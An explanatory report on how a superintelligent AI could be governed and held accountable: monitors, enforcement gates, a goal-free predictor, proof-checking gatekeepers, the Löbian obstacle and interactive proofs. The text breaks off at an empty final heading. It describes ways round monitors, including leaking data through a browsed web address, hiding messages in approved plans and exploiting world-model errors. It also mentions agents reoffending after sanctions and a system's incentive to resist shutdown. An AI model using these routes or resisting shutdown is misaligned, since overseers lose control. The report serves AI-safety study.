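# Holding a governed superintelligence accountable, and checking the system that governs it

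## What it means to govern a superintelligence and hold it accountable

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No publicly known system fits that description as of December 2026, though the strongest models have solved mathematical problems that defeated specialists for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI already monitors AI agents, which are models that act through software as well as answering questions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a tool that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect and can use a second model as the judge.

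Governing a superintelligence would mean making its actions pass through other AI agents, fixed rules and people with the power to watch and stop it. Terms for the parts of this arrangement vary, so this report uses the following ones. The central system is the more capable AI whose actions the other parts try to constrain. A governor is any AI agent, program or person with the power to watch, question or stop the central system. The governance layer consists of all the governors and the rules that connect them. Its governance protocol sets out who reviews what and what happens after each verdict. The governance layer also contains an enforcement layer, a simple non-AI part that grants or refuses permissions and cannot be persuaded. The capability gap is how far the central system's ability exceeds the governor's.

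Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction for AI in general, between a task layer, where the system does its work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor it and intervene. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. An overseer who is given the responsibility but lacks these provides only an illusion of control. If a system is far more capable than its overseers, they may not recognise that something is wrong, even if they still have the control to intervene.

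### An electricity grid as an example

Suppose a central system runs the electricity grid of a large region. The protocol below follows *Umbrella oversight architecture for AI safety* (2026), a proposal that a user posted on OpenAI's developer forum that June. The hard limits come from *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), a working prototype that checks grid commands from AI agents before they reach any equipment.

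1. The central system proposes to disconnect a heavily loaded transmission line so that a crew can repair it, and gives its reasons. It can only propose, because it holds no credentials for the switches.
2. Separate AI agents review the proposal independently. One looks for physical danger, another for signs of deception, and another compares the plan with what the grid's operators actually asked for.
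3. Each agent returns approve, warn or block. Say that two approve and the deception agent warns, because the work order behind the repair has an odd origin.
4. The enforcement layer calculates the state of the grid with the line out. Rafy's prototype refuses any command that would split the network, overload another line, push a generator past its limits or cut off more demand than a fixed budget allows. After a refusal nothing moves, and a human operator receives the list of breached limits. The reviewing agents cannot overrule it.
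5. The command happens to pass the hard limits, but the warning makes it a disputed case. It goes to a person, who approves or stops it, and the decision enters a log.

Designs differ on which actions that person must approve. The forum proposal lets low-risk actions go ahead automatically. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a design for a transmission control room, requires explicit and logged approval from a human operator for any tool that changes the state of the system. This rule is safer in principle, but Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that people who must approve everything soon approve out of habit. If a system issued thousands of commands an hour, its operator would also have little time for anything but approving them.

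The enforcement layer is the sturdiest part of the arrangement. In 500 trials in which Rafy simulated an attack, the source of proposals put forward 421 unsafe commands and the prototype released none. But the same model of the grid was used both to classify commands as unsafe and to check them, so these trials could not reveal errors in the model. When Rafy made the real lines 20% weaker than the model assumed, the prototype accepted 30% of the unsafe commands. The trusted base, meaning the parts that must be right for a guarantee to hold, therefore includes the estimate of the grid's current state, the model of the network, the list of limits and the controls on who can reach the switches, as well as the checking program. Xia (2026) points out in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that when a grid agent and its checker rely on the same data, their agreement adds no independent assurance.

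Hard limits also catch only what somebody thought to write down. Rafy's prototype checks one command at a time against one snapshot of the grid. A superintelligent system could in principle propose a year of switching operations that were each harmless but together left the region dependent on equipment only it knew how to run. Every command would pass, so the reviewing agents and the person at the desk would have to notice the pattern, and all of them would be less capable than the system that devised it.

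### What accountability would mean for an AI

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition. Bovens divides the process into informing, debating and judging, which *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) renames transparency, answerability and sanctionability. Rost's names are useful, but Bovens considers transparency necessary for accountability and not sufficient, since information can be open to everyone without any particular forum examining it.

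For the grid, transparency would mean a record of every command, the data behind it, the reasons the central system gave and, ideally, some view of the computation that produced them. Recording actions is the easy part. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37. Only 4 clearly showed that whoever validates the agent's work is independent of it, and 1 showed a way for an affected person to challenge the result. Developers may have controls that they do not describe publicly. With a superintelligence, even a complete and accurate record may be too complex for any reader to understand. Rost notes that methods for interpreting what happens inside a model remain partial.

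Answerability requires a conversation. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives an imagined example set after an earthquake, in which a robot delivers supplies hours late and the condition of the wounded worsens. A human operator asks why it did not take the direct route. The robot replies that a rescue robot was in the way and that the detour ran into an obstacle missing from the map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey, and it explains that a rule allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, while this one was two hours old. The operator then lowers the minimum age to one hour for all the robots. The exchange works because the operator can follow every answer and tell a good reason from a bad one. A central system far more capable than its questioner might give true answers that the questioner could not understand, or false ones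 that were easy to follow, and the questioner would have trouble telling whether an answer was true.

It is less obvious what a sanction on an AI could be. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests restricting an agent's access to communication networks, giving it a bank account that deactivates when empty, or making it pay for the computing power it uses. A sanctioned agent might escape all of these by copying itself and acquiring new credentials. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that dismissal, legal penalties and loss of reputation, which discipline human agents, are very hard to apply to AI agents. Switching off a system that does high-stakes work can itself cause great damage. Giving an AI something to lose could also backfire, since an agent that values its own money has a conflict of interest with the people it serves, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist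 shutdown.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues instead that penalties can work on an agent that feels no fear or pain. An agent is something that acts to bring about particular outcomes, so a penalty that puts those outcomes out of reach gives it a reason to act differently.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied sanctions in a simulated town where ten AI agents could punch, intimidate and rob one another. After 49 of 57 sanctions, the sanctioned agent offended again, typically within one simulated hour. When a rule blocked the offences in advance, none occurred. These results don't show that AI agents are immune to penalties, because all the agents ran on one family of models and a single agent, instructed to provoke conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. By the researchers' rough arithmetic, offending also brought a net gain. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence and a proven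 report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of offences, so the expected loss was at most about 69. In an earlier round, the main offender also reasoned that being reported was more of the conflict it was there to create. A penalty works only if it affects something the agent is pursuing, so whoever sets penalties for a superintelligence would have to know what it is pursuing.

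Punishment may be the wrong model. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that accountability requires sanctions, but that their purpose is to steer future behaviour, so the process should end in changes to the AI. Cranefield and Oren list remedies besides punishment: correcting the failure, compensating those it harmed and guaranteeing that it will not recur. For the grid, this could mean retraining the central system, narrowing its permissions or replacing it. Compensation would have to come from someone able to pay, so Kun lets a responsible party, such as the developer, answer for the AI.

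Choosing that party is hard because of what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to call to account. A governance layer adds more contributors. If the disconnected line causes a blackout, the central system proposed the action, two agents approved it, a program passed it and a tired operator clicked to confirm it. Bovens gives four ways to proceed: hold the organisation responsible as a body, hold its head responsible for everyone, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each by their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires somebody to work out what each part of the layer did and why.

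### Stopping, answering and accepting correction

When the enforcement layer refuses a command, it stops an act without anyone giving an explanation. Shi and DiFranzo write, "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." Bovens, too, treats accountability as only one form of control. It looks back at conduct, whereas orders, budgets and laws direct conduct beforehand. Stopping an action and demanding an answer for it can overlap. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences of being held accountable, so a reviewing agent that questions the central system about a plan and then blocks it is doing some of both.

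The distinction between stopping a system and making it answer for its actions matters because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Making it answer comes too late when an act can't be undone, but blocking an act doesn't remove its cause. In the simulated town, blocked agents kept trying, and in one run where the rules permitted a limited number of offences, agents who had used up their allowance for intimidation moved on to punching. Enforcement requires anticipating every harmful act, while a forum that asks why the central system keeps proposing such acts might find a single cause.

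Rost takes the term "corrigibility" from Soares and colleagues, for whom a corrigible agent cooperates with correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, despite having incentives to resist. Corrigibility is a disposition of the system, while accountability is a relationship between the system and somebody else, so either can exist without the other. A central system that accepted every correction would be perfectly corrigible even if the grid company controlling it used it to overcharge customers or never asked it a question. A minister who fights dismissal in the courts is accountable without being corrigible. For a superintelligence the two are hard to separate in practice, since a forum's judgement has little effect on a system that can refuse to be retrained or switched off.

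### Who guards the governor

Any such arrangement raises two questions. Can a less capable governor judge what the central system does? And who verifies that the governor is competent, honest and not captured by the central system or the people who run it?

Judging a system's conduct and vouching for whoever judges it are separate problems, because a reviewer may be skilled but corrupt, or honest but not skilled enough. The sequel to Cranefield and Oren's story shows how quickly the first problem leads to the second. To prevent another late delivery, the operator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and to postpone their maintenance. Several of them break down a few days later. The operator's supervisor then questions the operator, and it turns out that the operator never consulted a technician.

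That operator was only careless, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a dishonest one. They divided the agents of their town among three organisations and let one of them run the platform that blocked offences and judged complaints. No offences occurred while it was honest. Then the researchers programmed it to cheat. It let through 71 offences by its own side, upheld none of 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. These numbers follow from how the cheating was programmed, but the agents' reaction does not. They kept filing complaints that led nowhere, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it.

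The obvious remedy is to set a guard over the governor, but the Roman poet Juvenal raised an old objection when he asked who would guard the guards. He was writing a satire on marriage, in which friends advise a husband to lock up his wife under watch, and the wife plans ahead and begins with the guards. Some five centuries earlier, Plato took the opposite view. In the *Republic*, one of the speakers agrees with Socrates that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard, because a city should be able to trust the people it has chosen to protect it.

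Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, compared the two and showed that Juvenal's pessimism leads to a regress of guardians, in which the guards need guards, who need guards of their own, and so on without end. Because the supply of guardians is finite, the regress seems to rule out enforcement, though Hurwicz offered ways to escape it.

In AI, Plato's optimism corresponds to the hope of building a governor so reliable that it needs no supervision, and Juvenal's pessimism to the practice of adding another monitor. A developer can easily run a thousand copies of a reviewing agent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases, and an argument that misleads one of them may well mislead them all.

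## Designs for a governance layer and what can be proved about the governor

Extra copies of one reviewer add little, so most proposals for a governance layer use a checker that differs in kind from the central system it checks. The checker may have a narrower job, have no goals of its own, or only check proofs. Each design depends on assumptions, some of which are as hard to establish as the safety of the central system.

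### Dividing the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether a superintelligence has to be one agent. People want particular services from very capable AI, such as designing a drug, translating a contract or writing a program. Separate systems could provide these, each with a limited task, budget and deadline, and one of the services could be developing new ones. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services. Together the services might outperform people at nearly everything, although no single system would pursue a long-term goal.

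Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) applies the idea to decisions. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose one, and further systems carry out separate pieces of it. On the electricity grid, the system that devised a year of switching operations would neither judge the plan nor operate the switches.

This design avoids building a central system, so it needs developers who are willing to forgo one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observed that the leading companies were instead increasingly concentrating on general agents that plan and act across almost every task. The proposing and criticising systems also have to remain separate, because if they collude, they are in effect one agent again. Even without collusion, a planner, an executor and a checker that run in a loop can pursue a goal that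 none of them pursues alone. The people who choose among the plans still have to tell a good one from a bad one, with only the critics to help them.

### Agents that watch agents

A less radical approach leaves the working agents as they are and assigns other agents to watch them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *The Agent Behavior*, call this "Agent for Agent" and compare it to the independent regulators of a constitutional state. Their governance agents would follow a task agent from its first instruction, through its decisions, to the feedback it receives afterwards. Small probes would collect the task agent's logs and calls to other software. A model would learn how agents behave differently from people, and a reasoning stage would turn these differences into explicit rules using theorem provers. People would receive a report explaining each verdict.

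Such a governor can constrain only behaviour that leaves a trace the probes record. Zhang and colleagues assume that the traces are good because, in their account, an agent strictly follows its policy and logs its complete chain of decisions. This description fits a rule-based program much better than a language model, whose written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer.

Their case study doesn't test a governor either, because no governance agent watched the agents in it. It compares agents with people on two security tasks. One agent took 68 seconds to write a program for analysing network traffic, while people working with a language model needed about ten minutes. Another used two million tokens, the small units of text that models process, without breaking into a test system, and succeeded only after the researchers supplied structured hints. The design is still a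 proposal, and it doesn't solve the regress of guardians, since a governance agent would also need to be watched.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues see the danger in agency itself. An agent has goals and the means to act on them, so a governor that is an agent may have its own reasons to deceive. They propose a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts. Its world model generates theories that could account for the data and weighs them by probability, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. For example, someone could ask it how likely a switching plan is to cause a blackout and get a probability in return.

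To serve as a guardrail on another AI, the predictor would go through three steps.

1. It generates the plausible readings of a safety rule, such as "do not endanger the supply to hospitals".
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of those readings.
3. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

Vague rules lead to caution under this procedure, because an action has to be acceptable on every plausible reading. The guardrail would also refuse questions with nearly impossible premises. The probability of A given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X has probability zero, no answer is more correct than any other, so a hidden aim could determine which one is given.

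All this assumes that the predictor has no goals, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is hard to ensure. A forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a system that chooses among them also determines which outcome occurs. The researchers propose training the predictor on fixed data with a fixed objective, so that nothing that happens in the world can reward it. It would keep no memory from one question to the next, and users could ask it about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect.

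Bengio and colleagues also argue that training would disfavor theories with a hidden agenda. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less likely. This is true of an ideal reasoner, but the inference machine would be a neural network that only approximates one, and we can't infer from the calculation what such a network would learn during training. They call for more research on this point.

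A lack of goals also doesn't make a governor competent. When a superintelligent system proposed something unfamiliar, an honest but weaker predictor would often give a highly uncertain estimate of the risk, and a guardrail that blocked every such case would block much of what made the system useful. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor can also become more capable. Its training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to the right probabilities and make it safer. If so, building a very capable governor could keep the capability gap small. But they don't claim that the guardrail would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. In the short term they would adapt existing language models to the job, which they describe as not perfectly reliable.

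### A gatekeeper that asks for proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an action go ahead only with a certificate of its safety that others can check, not just an estimate. The design, which Dalrymple traces back to Drexler's open agency model, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the output meets the specification according to the world model. The central system can remain a black box because the certificate concerns what it proposes, not its internal workings.

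On the grid, the central system would submit its switching plan with a proof that no line would overload and that the chance of cutting off a hospital stayed below some limit. Rafy's prototype checks one command at a time, but a gatekeeper could handle a plan covering months, because the more capable central system would do the hard work of finding the proof. The gatekeeper could also stop a plan that slowly made the region dependent on the AI, but only if the specification covered dependence.

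A clever system might also hide something in a plan that passes, such as a message to another AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the original proposal, suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only one that solves the problem. The system could then only hand over that plan or withhold it, which leaves it one bit of influence. This works for tightly specified problems, but most real tasks have many acceptable solutions. For those, the reply suggests limiting how much freedom the system has to choose among them.

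Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing falls near the bottom, and only the top three levels, where the verifier can put a firm figure on what remains unchecked or on the chance of failure, count as strong guarantees. Even the best verifier depends on its world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute. A one-day guarantee then holds with probability at least 99.8%, but over a year that minimum falls to 59%. This is one reason they suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues.

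The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, set out to build such a system. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid. A year later, the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities by default.

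ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page as it stood in December 2026, reports that the agency cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications because it had expected that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this proved wrong. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has £59 million in funding and is due to end in late 2027. It concentrates on tools for producing verified software and hardware, and £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

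Neither the pace of AI nor the lack of international agreement is a technical failure of the gatekeeper. But the programme best placed to demonstrate a gatekeeper for a powerful AI acting in the physical world has turned to other work, so the design remains untested in that setting, which is where it matters most.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The main objection to the gatekeeper is that producing proofs is easier than applying them to the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply only to systems of symbols. Engineers formally verified software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate,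 even a perfect proof of the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

Proof looks even harder in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues list screening DNA orders as a possible application of their approach. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of a real one to start from. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimated that acquiring the missing knowledge would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

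A specification that forbids "harm" has no agreed boundary, so designers replace it with something they can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such substitutes tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them. A world model that predicts well can also be unsafe to rely on. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey drawing on 163 works, finds that errors in observation, memory, planning, execution or feedback can each lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

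Defenders of the design answer that a model can be right without being precise. In an example from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be correct and may be all the proof needs. Where the model can't predict something, such as how people will behave, it can list a range of possibilities and the verifier can require safety in every one. The same approach makes the virus easier to deal with. A screener would check whether any protein of the virus could get it into a human cell, without simulating a body, and refuse the order if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, a drawback the paper accepts. The check wouldn't catch a sequence that did harm in some other way, such as by coding for a toxin, so other dangers would need their own checks.

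A second line of defence is a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions while the system runs and hands control to a simpler backup when they diverge. The verifier then has to prove only that, for the next few steps, the backup could still recover the situation. This is much easier than proving that the advanced system will be safe indefinitely. Learned models may also become more dependable. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which systems learn simplified models of their surroundings, along with a measure of how much the simplification distorts.

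These replies are convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers understand the physics and a backup exists. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists grids and supply chains among the good uses, and rules out chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. It also limits the design to systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A superintelligence might well exceed that limit. A cautious model has to include everything the system could bring about, which is impossible if some of those effects are still undiscovered.

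Another problem with the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound is that it assumes the chance of a model error at each step has a known maximum, ε, regardless of how the plan was chosen. A central system that searches for plans that pass the check may end up favoring plans that rely on the model's errors, and ε could then be far larger than it was when engineers tested the model on ordinary operations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. That seems right, but the accurate model would be inside the central system. The governor needs a model that people can inspect and that doesn't depend on the honesty of the AI being governed. Their best reply is that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a written model at least lets other people look for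 the false ones.

### Verifying the gate and judging the rule

The enforcement layer is easier to verify than the world model because it is a program with a narrow job. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works at the company Mashin, describes what a proof about this layer can deliver. Any system that acts has two boundaries, one around what it can do and one around what its rules cover. In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, but a filter inspects only its outgoing email. The agent gets confidential data past the filter by putting it into a web address and having the browser visit that address.

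More monitoring shrinks such gaps but doesn't close them. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, and the agent takes 100 actions, each by a route chosen independently at random, the chance that at least one escapes the monitor is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that looked for the uncovered routes would need far fewer attempts to escape it.

McCann would instead separate computing from acting. The agent's program could run any computation, but it could act only by issuing structured requests, which a single gate would carry out or refuse. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever break a rule, but a gate can easily check whether a particular request carries the necessary permission. McCann used the proof assistant Rocq to check the 454 theorems in a companion paper, which include a proof that every action the system can express passes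 through the gate. Most existing agent software mixes computing with acting, so developers would have to rebuild it to get this guarantee.

In the browser example, however, the guarantee is only that the request reaches the gate. If the rule just checks whether the agent may browse, the gate will allow the visit and the data will leave. McCann acknowledges that a system of this kind with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy", and that people must still judge whether a policy is right.

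Better mathematics would not remove this limit, because a proof connects one precise statement with another. A proof can show that the gate releases only what the rule permits, because the gate's program and the rule are both written down. Proving that the rule permits only what is good for the people of the region would also require a precise statement of what is good for them, which nobody has written.

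A grid company could set a standard that no customer should lose power for more than an hour a year, and then prove that its rules meet this standard in its model. People could still ask whether an hour is acceptable for someone on a ventilator, or whether cheaper electricity would justify two. If the company answered with a more detailed standard, they could ask the same about that one. At some point people have to accept a standard because they judge it to be good.

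Proof makes it easier to see where people still need to use judgement. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to understand and audit. The ARIA programme therefore also includes work on tools for finding hidden assumptions and on ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risk.

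### Why a governor cannot vouch for its equal

As the central system improves, somebody will want to replace the governor with a better one, and the existing governor might have to approve its successor. Suppose it approves only what it can prove safe, reasoning in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. The successor also reasons in T, only faster. The successor will face decisions that nobody can list in advance, so the governor needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

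It can't get this assurance within T. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that if a formal system of this kind is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), it cannot prove its own consistency. Write □φ for "T proves φ". General soundness would mean that □φ → φ holds for every statement φ. Take φ to be "0 = 1". T can prove that this is false, so □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T never proves "0 = 1", and therefore that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T cannot prove that claim.

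Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that the problem goes beyond such odd cases. T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add "φ is false" to the axioms of T and call the result T′.
2. In T′, φ is false, so □φ must be false too. T′ therefore proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. T′ has therefore proved its own consistency.
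4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that, so T′ is inconsistent.
5. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

Let φ be the claim "disconnecting this line next March is safe". The governor can prove that its successor would be right about φ only if it can already prove φ itself. To approve the successor, the governor would have to work through every future decision in advance, which having a successor was meant to avoid. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

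The result rules out only one kind of assurance, the kind that a governor built entirely on proof would rely on. It gives no reason to think that the successor is unsound, and mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic without a proof of its consistency from within. The difficulty arises even when the two systems are equally capable, so the capability gap does not cause it.

A governor can avoid the obstacle by appointing a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If the governor's axioms include everything in T plus the assumption that T is sound, it can vouch for a successor that uses T alone. That successor can vouch only for something weaker still, so ten layers of added assumptions allow ten handovers. Harrison (2006) met the same limit in practice in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light*. Using the proof assistant HOL Light, Harrison could prove the consistency of HOL Light's own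 logic only by leaving one axiom out of the logic being checked or, for the complete logic, by adding a stronger axiom to the system doing the proof.

The governor can also settle for less than general trust. For any fixed length, T can prove that no proof up to that length is wrong about φ, because there are only finitely many to search. If one of them proves φ, then T proves φ too, and if none does, the claim holds because there is no such proof. Searching them all would be far too slow, but in practice the governor can ask the successor for each proof and check it. Once the governor has checked a proof of φ in T, it has proved φ itself and does not need to trust the successor. Dalrymple's gatekeeper works this way, so the Löbian obstacle does not affect it. However, the governor must check every decision, and the successor can act only where a proof exists.

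The remaining option is to replace certainty with probability. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) showed that a system can assign consistent probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it allows an arbitrarily small error. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) described a procedure that learns to estimate the probability of unproved mathematical statements and comes to treat its own later estimates as reliable. The procedure would take far too much computing power to run, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. A governor that was 99.9% confident in its successor would still be doing better than most human institutions, but whether that was good enough would depend on how much harm the successor could do in the other 0.1% of cases.

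An agent can also fail by trusting its successor too much. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines an agent that has to press a button eventually, but at no particular time. It trusts its successor to press the button, so it waits. Each successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

### The parts that have to be right

A governor that accepts only checked proofs has a small trusted base, at least on paper. Finding a proof can take great ability, but checking one is mechanical, since each line has to follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, so nobody has to understand the proof or the system that produced it. In this one setting, a very simple governor can reliably check a far more capable system.

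Ammann wants to extend the method to AI that controls machinery, using "certificates" that are hard to find and comparatively easy to check. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy. If it falls along every path the system can take, the system must settle down. An AI could search for such a function, and a small program would check it.

Verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by expert teams in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The teams attacked components such as seL4, the verified core of an operating system, on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Proof checkers may also be harder for AI to game than the usual tests. As Dalrymple told ARIA, this is because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a program can pass its tests by handling only the cases they include.

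But the checker is itself a program, and other programs produced it. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions that a machine can run. In the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with a hidden trap. The trap adds a secret way into one particular program, such as the one that checks passwords, and copies itself into each new version of the compiler. Its maker can then delete every trace of it from the source code. An auditor who reads all the source code will find nothing wrong, and rebuilding everything from that source with that compiler will reproduce the trap.

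The same trick could make a proof checker accept one special false proof, however carefully people had read its few hundred lines. Wheeler (2005) developed a test for it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. An auditor translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different maker, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code, and translation always gives the same output for the same input, the final result will be identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit. A hidden trap would show up as a difference. Wheeler later applied the test to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers.

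The second compiler can be slow and have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same trap. The test replaces trust in one maker with the much weaker assumption that two independent makers didn't plant the same trap, though it doesn't end the regress of guardians. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers and any others an auditor might choose. The test can't show whether the source code itself is good, so people still have to read it.

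Hardware belongs to the trusted base too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they ran on. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the proof describes the machine in front of them. The defenders propose tying each certificate to its system cryptographically and using hardware that reveals tampering, though Ammann still lists the link between certificate and system among the problems that need further work.

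None of these methods is easy to apply to a governor that is itself a neural network. No person wrote the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so there is no readable source code to compare them with. If the developer had made every training step repeatable, an auditor could in principle repeat the training on independent equipment and check for an identical result. A match would show that the network came from the stated data and training program, but not that it was honest, because training could produce a tendency to deceive even if nobody sabotaged it. The trusted base can include a few hundred lines of code when the governor's job is to check formal proofs, but it includes the whole network when the job is to judge whether a plan is wise or an explanation is truthful.

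## Results from computer science on checking a stronger system

A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof from a far more capable system, but much of what a central system tells its governors will come without a proof. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied what a weak judge can learn from a powerful adviser that may be lying. The judge can learn a surprising amount if the question has the right structure.

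### Why checking can be easier than doing

Recovering two 300-digit prime numbers from their product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption relies on that difficulty. Yet anyone who receives the two primes can confirm them with a single multiplication, which a computer can do almost instantly.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, generalises this difference. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) likens P to tasks that a person can do, and NP to tasks that a person can only judge once somebody else has done them.

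Some claims are harder to check than others. If the central system says that a switching plan keeps every power line within its limits, a governor can check this by recalculating the flows. If it says that no cheaper plan exists, the plan itself doesn't show this, and the governor would have to rule out every alternative.

Asking questions can help a judge check a claim about something they can't see. Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind judge, and an adviser claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. An adviser who sees the colours can always answer correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess. Guessing would succeed in 20 rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts, so 20 correct answers make the judge confident that the balls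 differ.

Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins can check the answer by questioning an all-powerful adviser. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of turns. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, so a judge with modest resources can check calculations that the judge would need longer than the age of the universe to repeat. The method turns the calculation into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the adviser lies about a polynomial, a point chosen at random will almost certainly expose the lie.

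This requires an exact mathematical description of the whole task. Whether a contract is fair depends on human judgement, for which nobody has a formula, so the judge can only ask a person and take the answer. The person is then a black box, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for calculations that consult one. A weak judge can still check an adviser's claims if a second adviser gains by exposing the first.

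### Two advisers who disagree

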